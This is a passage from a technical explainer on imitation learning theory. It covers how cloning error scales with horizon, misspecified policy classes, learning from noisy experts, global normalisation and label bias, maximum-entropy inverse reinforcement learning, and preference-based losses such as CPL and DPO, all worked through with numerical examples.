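Whether the rates depend on H is determined by whether the policy class contains the expert and by three features of the problem: how the policy uses its parameters, how large the total reward can be, and whether the expert's actions vary. Foster and colleagues derive the following rates, which omit constants and logarithmic factors. Πₕ is the class of policies available for a single step.

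| Policy and expert | One reward per attempt (R = 1) | Reward at every step (R = H) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared parameters, deterministic expert | log\|Π\|/n | H log\|Π\|/n |
| Separate parameters for each step, deterministic expert | H log\|Πₕ\|/n | H² log\|Πₕ\|/n |
| Shared parameters, stochastic expert | √(log\|Π\|/n) | H√(log\|Π\|/n) |

A policy shares parameters when the same weights choose the action at every step, as in a language model and nearly all robot policies. If each step has its own network, the number of candidate policies multiplies with every step, so log|Π| grows in proportion to H and the error bound depends on the horizon again. In that case, DAgger can still help by replacing R with μ in the bound.

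The best possible score also grows with H, so the losses in the right-hand column are less serious than they look. As a fraction of that score, the loss in the first row is the same at every horizon.

A stochastic expert slows learning. Halving the bound takes twice as many demonstrations for a deterministic expert but four times as many for a stochastic one, unless the expert's variation has little effect on the return. If the task gives a reward at every step, the number of demonstrations needed from a stochastic expert to keep the total loss fixed can grow with H². Foster and colleagues prove that no algorithm avoids this in general, even one that can query the expert.

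For deterministic experts, there is a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which every algorithm, interactive or not, loses at least a constant times H/n. Interaction therefore cannot improve on log-loss cloning for every policy class that shares parameters, though it can still help greatly in particular problems. In one two-step example, the expert's first action follows a complicated random pattern that takes many demonstrations to learn, but a simple second action repairs any mistake. Cloning has to learn the pattern, whereas DAgger can ignore it and learn the repair.

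Interactive methods outperform cloning in many published experiments, but Foster and colleagues point out that these comparisons typically do not isolate the effect of the loss. The early papers on interactive imitation used hinge or squared losses, so their experiments do not show how DAgger compares with log-loss cloning.

### Walker2d, BeamRider and brackets

Foster and colleagues tested their prediction by varying the horizon while keeping the number of demonstrations fixed. They used a trained network as the expert and gave the clone the same architecture with random initial weights, so the clone could in principle match the expert exactly. They also scaled the rewards so that the expert's average total was 1 at every horizon.

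In Walker2d, a simulation in which a two-legged stick figure learns to walk, the gap between clone and expert stayed roughly constant as the horizon rose from 50 to 500 steps. In the Atari game BeamRider, it shrank slightly. Foster and colleagues suggest this happens because longer recordings contain more data. With n demonstrations of H steps, a single policy learns from nH decisions.

In the language experiment, a small transformer had to complete a string of three kinds of brackets so that each bracket closed in the right order, with a reward of 1 for a valid string. Unlike in Walker2d, the gap grew with H when the number of demonstrations was fixed. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the task, since longer strings require a more complex policy and therefore a larger policy class. They show that the product of the norms of the expert network's weight matrices, a rough measure of complexity,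 also grew with H. In a simple driving game, both the gap and this measure grew only slightly. The explanation is plausible, but weight norms are an indirect measure, and the bracket task is the closest of the four to ordinary text generation, so the flat curves from Walker2d may not carry over to language models.

In a Walker2d training run with 500 demonstrations of 500 steps each, checkpoints with lower held-out log-loss earned more reward. The left-or-right example showed the opposite because the memoryless clone could not represent the expert. In Walker2d, held-out squared error predicted reward less well than log-loss did, and some checkpoints with nearly the same error earned quite different rewards. Training on squared error still worked about as well overall as training on log-loss.

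### When no available policy matches the expert

The guarantee changes when the policy class does not contain the expert. This misspecification is common. A robot may lack information that its demonstrator had, and a small language model may be unable to reproduce a larger one. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) compares the learned policy with the best policy in the class. The approximation factor is the learned policy's squared Hellinger distance to the expert, given unlimited data, divided by the best policy's. A factor of 1 would mean that training finds the best available policy. For the log-loss, the factor can grow in proportion to H.

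An invented example shows how. An expert answers a question in English 99% of the time and in Welsh 1% of the time, always with the same H-token answer in each language. A developer has two candidate policies:

- Candidate A matches the expert in English and begins in Welsh equally often, but after the first Welsh token it gives each correct token a probability of only 0.01.
- Candidate B knows both languages but begins half of its answers with a wrong token that ruins them.

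A's expected log-loss exceeds the expert's by 0.01 × 4.605 × (H − 1), or about 0.046 for each token after the first. B's exceeds it by log 2 = 0.693 at any length. When H is 17 or more, B has the lower loss, so training selects it, even though A answers correctly 99% of the time and B only 50%. The squared distances to the expert are 0.02 for A and 0.59 for B. More demonstrations would not help, because they would only make the estimates of the same two losses more precise.

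This happens because the loss penalises improbable events without limit. A rare kind of trajectory that the policy cannot reproduce adds a little loss at every step, and over a long trajectory the total outweighs the loss from frequent failures elsewhere. If the policy assigns a recorded action probability zero, the loss is infinite and the approximation factor has no limit. When the expert's probability for an action is at most W times the policy's, Rohatgi and colleagues prove a factor of about H log W/δ, where δ is again the allowed chance of failure.

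In principle the dependence on H is avoidable. The ρ-estimator, a method from statistics, compares each policy π with every rival π′ in the class. For each recorded trajectory it calculates the ratio x between the trajectory's probabilities under π and π′, and scores it with

τ(x) = (√(1/x) − 1) / (√(1/x) + 1)

Here τ names the scoring function, not a trajectory. The score lies between −1 and 1, and is 0 when both policies give the trajectory equal probability. The method finds each policy's highest total score against any other policy, then chooses the policy for which this is lowest. In the example, A scores about −0.17 against B on each English answer and nearly +1 on each Welsh one, for an average of −0.16, so the method chooses A however long the answers are. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the method's approximation factor is constant.

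This sequence-level objective differs from cloning even though it uses only demonstrations. If −log x replaced the bounded score, the rival's log-probability would become a separate term that doesn't affect the choice of π, and the method would reduce to the ordinary log-loss. The objective differs from cloning because it compares whole trajectories with a bounded score. This comparison also makes the method impractical for training a large network, because the score doesn't split into steps and the search has to consider every rival.

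Comparing a handful of finished policies takes much less computation. Rohatgi and colleagues propose training several policies with the log-loss on separate parts of the data, then using the ρ-estimator on held-out data to choose among them. This removes the factor 1/δ but leaves the factor H log W. If the expert is a model whose probabilities are available, they also propose preventing infinite penalties by replacing log π(a|s) with log((1 − λ)π(a|s) + λπ*(a|s)), where π* is the expert and λ is a small constant.

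No per-step objective can do much better. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any method that fits the policy one step at a time, using only the expert's behaviour up to that step, must sometimes have an approximation factor proportional to H. The result also covers some interactive methods. It is limited, however, because the proof uses policies with separate parameters for each step and an example in which the best policy's squared distance to the expert is only 2⁻ᴴ. At H = 20 this is about one in a million, so even 20 times that distance would be too small to notice. The evidence against the log-loss is stronger, because its factor of H also appears in examples with larger distances.

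Rohatgi and colleagues then ask whether any fast algorithm could avoid the problem. They study a simplified language model with fixed features, where only the final softmax layer is trained. Minimising the log-loss is easy for this model, but they prove that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can bring the approximation factor far below every fixed power of H. The assumption, known as learning parity with noise, is that no fast algorithm can recover a hidden set of bits from examples, some of them wrong, of whether their sum is odd or even. The proof does not rule out a factor such as √H, and it does not apply when the learner can see the expert's probabilities, as in distillation.

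Training on blocks of actions is a compromise. If an algorithm learns each block of K steps with a constant approximation factor, the factor for the whole sequence falls from H to H/K. Rohatgi and colleagues give such an algorithm for a vocabulary of two tokens, but its running time rises steeply with K. Robot policies such as ACT also predict actions in chunks, which shortens the sequence of decisions. Chunking alone does not produce the theoretical gain, because if the policy still conditions on every earlier action, the log-losses within a chunk add up to the same total as before. The improvement has to come from a more robust loss on each chunk.

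### When the expert makes mistakes

A clone with a perfect guarantee still copies the expert who made the recordings, slips included. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, ask what it takes to match the expert as it would have behaved without the slips. In their model, the recorded expert follows the clean policy with probability 1 − η at each step and draws from an error distribution with probability η:

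recorded policy = (1 − η) × clean policy + η × errors

A recording of H steps is free of errors with probability (1 − η)ᴴ. For η = 0.1, that is about one recording in 38,000 at H = 100 and one in 1.4 billion at H = 200. In the worst case, a single error takes the attempt into states from which it never returns, so only the error-free recordings show what the clean expert does late in the task. Sriraman and colleagues prove that the number of recordings needed can grow like (1 − η)⁻ᴴ, even when the clean expert is deterministic and the learner is given both η and the error distribution. With one error in 1,000 steps, however, (1 − η)⁻ᴴ is only 1.1 at H = 100. This worst case becomes a problem when the expected number of errors per attempt, ηH, is well above 1.

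Querying the expert on the learner's own states avoids this growth because the expert's errors affect only the labels, not the states visited. The learner can reach step 100 by its own actions, and if the clean expert is deterministic, the label there is right with probability at least 0.9. Sriraman and colleagues describe an algorithm called NAIL that keeps a weight for each candidate policy and runs the weighted mixture. It then raises the weights of the policies that best predict the expert's labels, after allowing for the known error rate. In their bound, the number of rounds it needs grows with H², so doubling the horizon H multiplies that number by four instead of squaring it.

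This guarantee assumes that the learner knows how the expert errs. Otherwise the problem may have no solution, because a habitual mistake looks the same as a deliberate choice. When the noise is unknown, Sriraman and colleagues prove a result only for deterministic clean experts whose errors are limited in frequency and not too concentrated on any one action. Under those conditions, the number of rounds does not depend on H.

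When the expert is a language model, this kind of querying is the on-policy distillation described earlier. The experiments compare supervised fine-tuning, ordinary on-policy distillation and a practical version of NAIL, which omits the weighting of candidates and trains one network by gradient descent. This version differs from ordinary on-policy distillation mainly in that the student always generates its most probable token instead of sampling. This keeps random sampling errors out of the text that the teacher evaluates.

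In the first experiment, a small transformer added 31 numbers modulo 7 and wrote down the intermediate results. With a clean teacher, most methods worked and supervised fine-tuning learned fastest, as the theory predicts. In the noisy condition, each token had a 20% chance of corruption until the first error, after which every remaining token was corrupt. Both versions of NAIL reached perfect accuracy, while fine-tuning and ordinary on-policy distillation learned nothing, even after more than a million interactions with the teacher. The design of the noise explains much of this difference. Even if a solution took only 31 tokens, about one recording in 1,000 would be clean, and the text after the first error was useless. A human demonstrator who makes a mistake and then recovers would produce far more useful recordings.

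The other experiment used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model as the teacher and a 270-million-parameter one as the student. The clean teacher sampled at temperature 1 and solved 59.89% of the problems. The noisy teacher sampled at temperature 4, with all logits divided by 4 before the softmax, and solved none. With the clean teacher, every on-policy method clearly beat supervised fine-tuning. The student was much smaller than the teacher, so misspecification may account for this advantage.

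With the noisy teacher, only the version of NAIL that minimises the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence achieved more than zero accuracy. This divergence averages the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities over the student's tokens instead of the teacher's. A teacher that solves no problems can still be informative because temperature does not change how it ranks the tokens by probability. In the earlier example with logits of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 4 lowers the probability of the best token from 0.665 to 0.419, but that token is still the most probable. A student that sees the right prefix and always takes the top token can therefore do better than its teacher's samples. Human errors may not preserve this ranking, so the result applies more directly to distillation than to learning from people.

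### Matching the expert's states without asking the expert

Before teacher models made such queries easy, researchers looked for ways to correct the learner in the states it reaches without an interactive expert. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward under which the demonstrations score well, then trains the policy on that reward. A related method, generative adversarial imitation learning, trains the learner to match the expert's distribution of states and actions. In both methods, the learner has to act in the environment, or at least know its dynamics, but the expert doesn't have to be available during training. In 2023, SequenceMatch applied distribution matching to text and added a backspace action so that the language model could delete a token after a mistake.

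Knowing the dynamics can reduce the number of demonstrations needed. Foster and colleagues cite results for small, finite problems with separate parameters at each step, where the number falls from order H² to order H^(3/2). They expect methods that use the dynamics to help in some situations but not all.

The case for matching the expert's visited states is weaker in ordinary text generation, where the model has no backspace action. The last state contains all the earlier tokens, so a policy that matches the expert's distribution of final states also matches its distribution of trajectories. Maximum likelihood already achieves this when the model class contains the expert and there is enough data. Matching visited states can therefore improve on cloning only by using a different measure of distance between distributions, which matters when the model class does not contain the expert, or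 by making better use of limited data. If a teacher model is available, on-policy distillation is usually simpler, because the teacher's probabilities give a target at every token and there is no reward to infer.

### A horizon test

A developer can check whether compounding error matters for a particular task by repeating the experiment of Foster and colleagues:

1. Choose three or four horizons, for example 50, 100, 200 and 500 steps, and record the same number of trajectories at each.
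2. Train a fresh policy at each horizon with the log-loss, using the same architecture and several random seeds.
3. Run each policy at the horizon on which it trained, and measure its success rate and the expert's.
4. Plot the gap between the two rates against H.

The number of trajectories, not the number of recorded steps, has to stay fixed across horizons, because the theory counts each trajectory as one sample. A separate policy should also be trained at each horizon. A policy trained on 50-step recordings that fails independently in 1% of steps will complete 61% of attempts at 50 steps but only 13% at 200. That decline would show that the policy does not extend to attempts longer than those it has seen, but not that cloning fails when the demonstrations are long as well.

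If the gap grows, the developer should double the number of demonstrations at the longest horizon and repeat the measurement:

| Result | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The gap is flat or shrinks with H | Cloning copes with the horizon | Keep the log-loss; add demonstrations if the gap is too large |
| The gap grows with H, but more demonstrations close it | Longer attempts need a more complex policy | Collect more demonstrations |
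| The gap grows with H, and more demonstrations barely help | Misspecification or incomplete training | Train longer, then add history or enlarge the model |
| The expert's own success rate falls with H | The expert's errors accumulate | Query the expert on the learner's states |

A 5-point change in success rate between horizons is hard to detect with fewer than several hundred attempts at each, because at a success rate of 80% the standard error is 4 percentage points with 100 attempts and 2 with 400. The tasks should also differ only in length. If the 500-step tasks involve harder objects or questions than the 50-step ones, the plot mixes the effect of horizon with the effect of task difficulty.

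Before adopting a full interactive method, the developer can ask the expert to label a few dozen of the clone's own attempts. If the clone disagrees with the expert about as often in these states as in held-out recordings, unfamiliar states are not the main problem. If it disagrees much more often, starting after its first mistake, that is direct evidence of compounding error, and the new labels can serve as the first round of DAgger.

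## Normalising over whole sequences

Behaviour cloning makes the probabilities of the available actions add up to one at every step. In 2001 Lafferty, McCallum and Pereira introduced the conditional random field, which adds up unnormalised step scores along a sequence and normalises once over all possible sequences. The loss is still the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrations, and training requires no outcomes or comparisons, but the fitted model can behave differently from a cloned one.

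### One division per step or one per sequence

Let ρ(s, a) be the raw score, such as a logit, that a network gives to action a in state s. Andor, Alberti and colleagues (2016), in *Globally Normalized Transition-Based Neural Networks*, compare the two ways of turning such scores into the probability of a sequence:

| | Local normalisation | Global normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | ∏ₜ exp ρ(sₜ, aₜ) / Z(sₜ) | exp(Σₜ ρ(sₜ, aₜ)) / Z_G |
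| Normaliser | Z(s) sums exp ρ(s, a) over the actions in s | Z_G sums exp(Σₜ ρ) over all sequences |
| Loss | −Σₜ ρ(sₜ, aₜ) + Σₜ log Z(sₜ) | −Σₜ ρ(sₜ, aₜ) + log Z_G |

The local model is the softmax policy of the earlier sections. Its normalisers depend on the states a sequence passes through, whereas Z_G is the same for every sequence with the same input. In *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing*, Ou (2022) uses the broader term energy-based models for distributions defined by unnormalised scores, where the energy is the negative of the score.

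*Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) gives an example of the difference. A model writes three binary digits, with every string equally likely, and a filter permits only strings with exactly one 1. Global normalisation gives 001, 010 and 100 a probability of 1/3 each. Local normalisation splits the probability equally between 0 and 1 at the first digit. Only 00 can follow a 1, so 100 gets a probability of 1/2, while 001 and 010 split the other half equally and get 1/4 each.

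A state with only one continuation passes on all the probability it receives, however poor that continuation is. Researchers call this label bias. Training could remove the bias in this example, because a local model trained on equal numbers of the three strings would learn to begin with 0 two-thirds of the time, but it cannot do so if the right first choice depends on something the model has not yet seen.

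### Two inputs with the same beginning

Andor and colleagues prove this with a tagging task, in which the model assigns one tag to each input symbol. The data contain only two examples: the input a b c with the tags A B C, and the input a b e with the tags A D E. The right tag for b therefore depends on the third symbol, but the score for each tag may use only the earlier tags and the input up to that position.

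Under local normalisation, the probability of A B C given a b c is at most the probability of choosing B after A, having seen a b. The probability of A D E given a b e is at most the probability of choosing D in the same situation. The probabilities of these two choices add up to at most 1, so the probabilities of the two correct outputs do too. If both inputs are equally common, the best the model can do is give each correct output a probability of 1/2, even with a larger network or more data.

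For the global model, Andor and colleagues use a single parameter, α. A sequence scores α for each pair of adjacent tags that occurs in the data (AB, BC, AD or DE) and α for each symbol-and-tag pair that occurs there. For the input a b c, the highest totals are:

| Tags | Adjacent tags found in the data | Symbol-and-tag pairs found in the data | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A B C | 2 | 3 | 5α |
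| A D E | 2 | 2 | 4α |
| A D C | 1 | 3 | 4α |

Five possible tags give 125 sequences, and the other 122 score 3α or less. At α = 5, A B C has a probability of 0.986. By symmetry, A D E has the same probability when the input is a b e, so the two probabilities add up to 1.97. Both approach 1 as α grows.

The global model's scores are subject to the same left-to-right restriction. But when the third symbol is c, the sequence A D E has a lower total score, and its share of the probability goes to A B C. The local model has already assigned some probability to A D and must divide all of it among the continuations of A D, even though none of them fits.

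Letting the local model look one symbol ahead solves this example. But Andor and colleagues point out that any fixed amount of lookahead fails if the middle b is repeated often enough, so only access to the whole input removes the restriction entirely.

The global model needs the third symbol to determine the second tag. A tagger can wait for that symbol, but a robot must act before it observes what follows. Normalising over action sequences given all the recorded observations produces a model that infers in hindsight what the expert probably did. Such a model can help label a log, but a robot can't use it as a policy because it depends on future observations.

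### The gradient and the cost of the sum

Differentiating the global log-likelihood gives

∇ log p_G = Σₜ ∇ρ(sₜ, aₜ) − E[Σₜ ∇ρ(sₜ, aₜ)]

where the first sum runs over the demonstration and the expectation E is over sequences drawn from the model. If the score is a weighted sum of features, this is the observed feature count minus the expected one. In the tagging example, the demonstration contains five matching pairs. At α = 0 all 125 sequences are equally likely and contain 1.12 matching pairs on average, so the gradient is 3.88. At α = 5 it has fallen to about 0.014.

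The local gradient also subtracts an expectation, but only over the possible actions in each recorded state. The global expectation covers whole sequences, including states that no demonstration visited. Global training can therefore lower the scores of bad continuations from those states.

Z_G is hard to compute because it sums over every possible sequence, and with a vocabulary of 32,000 there are about 10⁴⁵ sequences of ten tokens. In tagging, when each score depends only on adjacent tags, dynamic programming can compute the sum without listing every sequence. For a 20-word sentence and 45 tags, it replaces a sum over about 10³³ sequences with one pass through about 38,000 pairs of adjacent tags. This method does not work when a network's scores depend on all the earlier actions.

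Andor and colleagues approximate Z_G with beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the best partial sequences at each step. Training works as follows:

1. Extend the partial sequences in the beam by one action and keep the highest-scoring ones.
2. If the correct partial sequence drops out, stop and put it back in the set.
3. Replace Z_G with the sum over this set and take a gradient step on the actions so far.
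4. If the correct sequence survives to the end, use the final beam instead.

They train the network with the local loss first, which reaches the same accuracy much faster than global training from the start.

This initialisation does not always work. Adding 10 to every logit at one step leaves a local loss unchanged, but in a global model it would favour every sequence that passes through that step's state. In *An Empirical Investigation of Global and Local Normalization*, Goyal, Dyer and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2019) tested a German–English translation model, whose BLEU score (a measure of overlap with reference translations) fell from 27.62 to 4.30 when beam search used the raw scores. To fix this, they added a penalty on (log Z(s))² to the local loss, which keeps each step's normaliser close to one and makes scores comparable across steps.

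### Reported gains, 2016 to 2021

In 2016 Andor and colleagues reported the best results published up to then for parsing sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. Their parser links each word to the word it depends on, and global normalisation raised the share of correct links from 93.59% to 94.61%. Most of the gain required retraining the whole network. On development data, retraining only the final layer with the global loss raised accuracy from 93.32% to 93.45%, while retraining every layer raised it to 94.38%.

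Their sentence-compression experiment shows label bias in a trained model. The model marks each word of a news sentence as one to keep or drop. For one sentence about a court appearance by Pervez Musharraf, the local model gave a sensible compression a probability of 0.13 and the empty compression 0.16, so a better search returned the empty one. The global model gave the empty compression a probability of less than 0.0001.

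The gains depend heavily on how much of the input the local model has access to. Goyal and colleagues tested this with supertagging, which assigns one of 1,284 detailed grammatical labels to each word. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *A Globally Normalized Neural Model for Semantic Parsing*, translated questions into database queries. They trained the model to score the correct output a fixed margin above those found by beam search, instead of estimating Z_G.

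| Task and source | Input visible at each step | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing, Andor and colleagues | Words so far | 81.35% | 93.60% |
| Parsing, Andor and colleagues | Later words too | 93.07% | 94.01% |
| Supertagging, Goyal and colleagues | Words so far | 83.35% | 85.50% |
| Supertagging, Goyal and colleagues | Whole sentence | 92.78% | 92.63% |
| Translation (BLEU), Goyal and colleagues | Whole sentence | 27.71 | 29.27 |
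| Queries, small ATIS dataset, Huang and colleagues | Whole question | 75.63% | 76.32% |
| Queries, larger Spider dataset, Huang and colleagues | Whole question | 73.79% | 73.69% |

The translation result looks like an exception, but global normalisation brought no improvement over the best local model. Both models in that row started from the version with the penalty on normalisers, which had cost about one BLEU point, and a local model trained from an ordinary start reached 29.28. Goyal and colleagues attribute the apparent exception to a second kind of label bias, which arises from beam search even when the whole input is visible. In a local model, the probabilities of a wrong partial translation's continuations must add up to one, so some of them can push continuations of the right one out of the beam. A global model can give all the wrong translation's continuations low scores.

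Huang and colleagues suggest that the pretrained encoder they used for Spider learned the step probabilities well enough to leave little label bias. Spider also had more training examples than ATIS, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the encoder from that of the data.

### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply global normalisation to behaviour. The score of a trajectory is its total reward, and the reward is a weighted sum of features:

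p(τ) = exp(Σₜ r(sₜ)) / Z

Ziebart and colleagues aim to infer the weights from demonstrations. Many distributions over trajectories reproduce the expert's average feature counts. They choose the one with the highest entropy because it adds no preference beyond those counts. This distribution has the exponential form, so two trajectories with the same reward are equally probable, and an extra unit of reward multiplies the probability by e, about 2.72. The gradient is again observed minus expected feature counts. If the recorded trips contain 6 motorway miles on average and the model's trips contain 4, training raises the weight on motorway miles.

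Ziebart and colleagues contrast this with a model that chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of the best reward still obtainable after it. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first road. The action-based model gives the separate route a probability of 1/2 and the others 1/4 each, as in the example with binary digits. These probabilities change for the return trip because the routes branch in a different order. The global model gives each route a probability of 1/3 in both directions.

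"Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning" compared a global model, which normalises over whole routes, with an action-based model, which normalises over the choices at each step. The data were GPS records of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles on a network of more than 300,000 road segments. To reduce computation, the global model was normalised over a smaller class of reasonably good routes. Its most probable route was only slightly more accurate, sharing 78.79% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 77.30% for the action-based model. It improved the probabilities much more, raising the average log-probability of a route from −7.91 to −6.85, which makes a typical route about 2.9 times as probable.

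When transitions are random, Ziebart and colleagues' model can give risky actions too much probability. They multiply each trajectory's weight by its transition probabilities and assume that randomness has little effect on behaviour. Suppose a safe action earns 2, while a gamble earns 10 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing. The gamble's weight is 0.01 × e¹⁰ + 0.99 = 221 and the safe action's is e² = 7.4, so the model predicts the gamble 97% of the time, although its expected reward is only 0.1. A later version, maximum causal entropy, weights actions by expected future value and predicts the gamble 13% of the time. The two versions agree in text generation, where transitions are certain.

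### What a next-token model has to learn

A language model sees the whole prompt before it writes the first token of its answer, so the tagging counterexample does not apply to it. Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, show exactly how a local model can match a global one. Let r(s, a) be the global model's step score and s′ the text after adding token a. The local model needs the logits

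q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′), where V(s) = log Σₐ exp q(s, a)

and V(s′) is zero once the text has ended. V adds up the weight of all possible continuations. In the example with binary digits, every permitted string has a score of zero, so V is log 2 after an initial 0 and log 1 = 0 after an initial 1. The softmax of these values gives 2/3 and 1/3, which makes the three strings equally probable.

Computing V directly would take as much work as computing Z_G. Training on demonstrations avoids this because the local and global log-losses have the same minimum if the scoring functions are unrestricted, as Blondel and colleagues prove. In their tests with tiny vocabularies and short sequences, where they could compute Z_G exactly, both losses converged to this minimum along nearly the same path.

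Blondel and colleagues argue that the minimum of the next-token loss already includes lookahead, so any failure to plan must come from the difficulty of reaching that minimum. They are responding to critics who call next-token training short-sighted because each loss term concerns a single token. Reaching the minimum could still be very difficult, because the local network has to predict the combined weight of all possible futures from the past alone, whereas a global network scores the finished text. Their error bound is also loose for long texts. If every logit is within 0.01 of its ideal value, the bound still allows a Kullback–Leibler divergence as high as 20 over 1,000 tokens.

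For some distributions the minimum is probably out of reach. In *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, Lin, Jaech and colleagues point out that a standard next-token model does only a polynomial amount of computation per token, so it cannot represent distributions whose next-token probabilities take more than that to compute. Suppose each text is a very large sudoku followed by its solution. A global model can check a finished solution quickly, but a local model may have to solve the puzzle before it writes the first digit of the solution. More data and training do not remove this limit, although a model that writes out intermediate reasoning can do more computation before it answers. Energy-based models avoid the limit but do not allow efficient sampling.

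### Energy-based language models since 2025

Most recent proposals keep the next-token model and add an energy to it. *Residual Energy Based Models for Text Generation*, an early example, multiplies the next-token model's probability for a complete text by the exponential of a learned correction. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) credits such corrections with improving coherence across a whole text. The survey *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025) notes that the correction is trained with contrastive objectives, which teach the model to tell real text from generated text. Some of the improvement may therefore come from this contrastive training and not from global normalisation.

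*Think Consistently, Reason Efficiently* (2025) argues that normalising each step separately does not explicitly encourage consistency across a chain of reasoning. Its method reweights the next-token distribution with a learned measure of reasoning quality. Blondel and colleagues' result weakens the argument about normalisation, but a measure of quality can still add information that the demonstrations lack. The word "energy" in a model's description does not by itself show that the model normalises over whole sequences. In *NRGPT* (2025), for example, it describes how the network turns each token into the next one.

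Reinforcement learning for language models also leads to a globally normalised distribution. When training maximises reward minus the divergence from a reference policy, a fixed earlier version of the model, Blondel and colleagues give the ideal result as

p*(y) = p_ref(y) exp(R(y)) / Z

where R(y) is the reward of the complete response y and p_ref(y) its probability under the reference policy. This is the taxi model with p_ref as an additional weight. Drawing samples from p* directly is usually impractical, so training fits a next-token model to it.

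Label bias can also return after training, when a developer blocks tokens that would break a required format. In the three-digit example, the filter renormalises the probabilities at each step regardless of how many valid endings remain. Generating complete strings without the filter and discarding the invalid ones gives each valid string its correct probability of 1/3. This takes 8/3 attempts on average in the example, but it would take far too many for a format the model rarely produces by itself.

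## Learning from pairs of better and worse trajectories

So far the training data have been demonstrations, which a policy should imitate. They can also be comparisons, in which someone watches two attempts and says which was better. Neither attempt has to be good, so comparisons can come from people who could not perform the task themselves. Comparisons can also be used to steer a policy away from recorded behaviour.

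The usual model of such judgements, the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, gives each trajectory a score and converts the difference into a probability:

P(τ⁺ preferred to τ⁻) = σ(score(τ⁺) − score(τ⁻)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here τ⁺ is the trajectory the labeller chose and τ⁻ is the one the labeller rejected. If their scores are equal, the probability is 0.5, and if τ⁺ scores 4 higher, it is 0.982. In the losses below, each score is a sum of log-probabilities over the steps of a trajectory. Because log σ is curved, the loss does not split into one term per step, and the update for each step depends on every other step in both trajectories.

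### Scoring behaviour by its regret

Older methods score each short clip, or segment, by its total reward. They fit a reward model to the comparisons and then train a policy on that reward with reinforcement learning. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) argues that this score misrepresents how people judge. Suppose a robot earns 1 for reaching a cup and 0 otherwise. In one segment its hand moves towards the cup without reaching it, and in another its hand moves away. Both segments have a total reward of 0, but an observer would prefer the first.

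Hejna and colleagues use regret instead, following Knox and colleagues (2022). The regret of a segment is the expected return lost by taking its actions instead of optimal ones. It equals the negative sum of the optimal advantages A*(s, a). Moving away from the cup has a negative advantage, so the second segment has the higher regret.

The next step replaces the unknown advantage with the policy itself. In maximum-entropy control, the policy maximises its reward plus a bonus for randomness, −α log π(a|s) at every step. The temperature α sets the size of the bonus. The best policy is then a softmax of the optimal action values:

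π*(a|s) = exp(Q*(s, a)/α) / exp(V*(s)/α), where V*(s) = α log Σₐ exp(Q*(s, a)/α)

Taking logarithms gives

α log π*(a|s) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s) = A*(s, a)

With α = 1 and action values of 2, 1 and 0, V* is 2.408. The advantages are −0.408, −1.408 and −2.408, and their exponentials are the action probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. With the entropy bonus, the average advantage over the policy's actions is −α times the policy's entropy instead of zero.

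Substituting α log π for the advantage turns the preference model into a loss for the policy:

L = −log σ(α Σ₊ γᵗ log π(aₜ|sₜ) − α Σ₋ γᵗ log π(aₜ|sₜ))

The sums Σ₊ and Σ₋ run over the steps of τ⁺ and τ⁻. This method, contrastive preference learning, requires no reward model, value function or new attempts by the policy. Suppose the policy assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 to the three actions of the better trajectory, and 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 to those of the worse one. With α = γ = 1, the sums are −1.022 and −3.101, the difference is log 8 = 2.079, and the loss is 0.118.

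Hejna and colleagues prove that minimising this loss recovers the optimal policy, given unlimited comparisons that follow the regret model. They also prove that the learned policy is optimal for some reward function, however few comparisons there are. The second guarantee is weak because any policy that gives every action a positive probability is optimal for the reward α log π(a|s), even one that fails at the task.

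### Adding a reference policy

Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023 for language models, starts from a different assumption: labellers prefer the trajectory with the higher total reward. It also replaces the entropy bonus with a penalty, of strength β, for diverging from a reference policy. The optimal advantage then becomes β log(π*/π_ref), and the loss is

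L = −log σ(β Σ₊ log(π/π_ref) − β Σ₋ log(π/π_ref))

To see why this loss works with labels based on reward, write out the advantage at one step. With γ = 1 and deterministic transitions,

β log(π*(aₜ|sₜ)/π_ref(aₜ|sₜ)) = rₜ + V*(sₜ₊₁) − V*(sₜ)

Over a whole trajectory, each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves

β Σₜ log(π*/π_ref) = R(τ) + V*(s_H) − V*(s₀)

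where R(τ) is the total reward. After a complete attempt no reward remains to be earned, so V*(s_H) is zero. If both attempts began in the same state, they also share V*(s₀), which disappears from the difference. Suppose V*(s₀) is 3 and the attempts earned 5 and 1. Their scores are 2 and −2, which differ by 4, exactly as the rewards do.

*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (Truong, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) derives the same loss for tool-using language agents from the globally normalised distribution of the previous section. The shared term in this derivation is β log Z, which depends only on the query. For a single written answer, the trajectory and original versions of the loss are identical, because the log-probability of an answer is already the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities.

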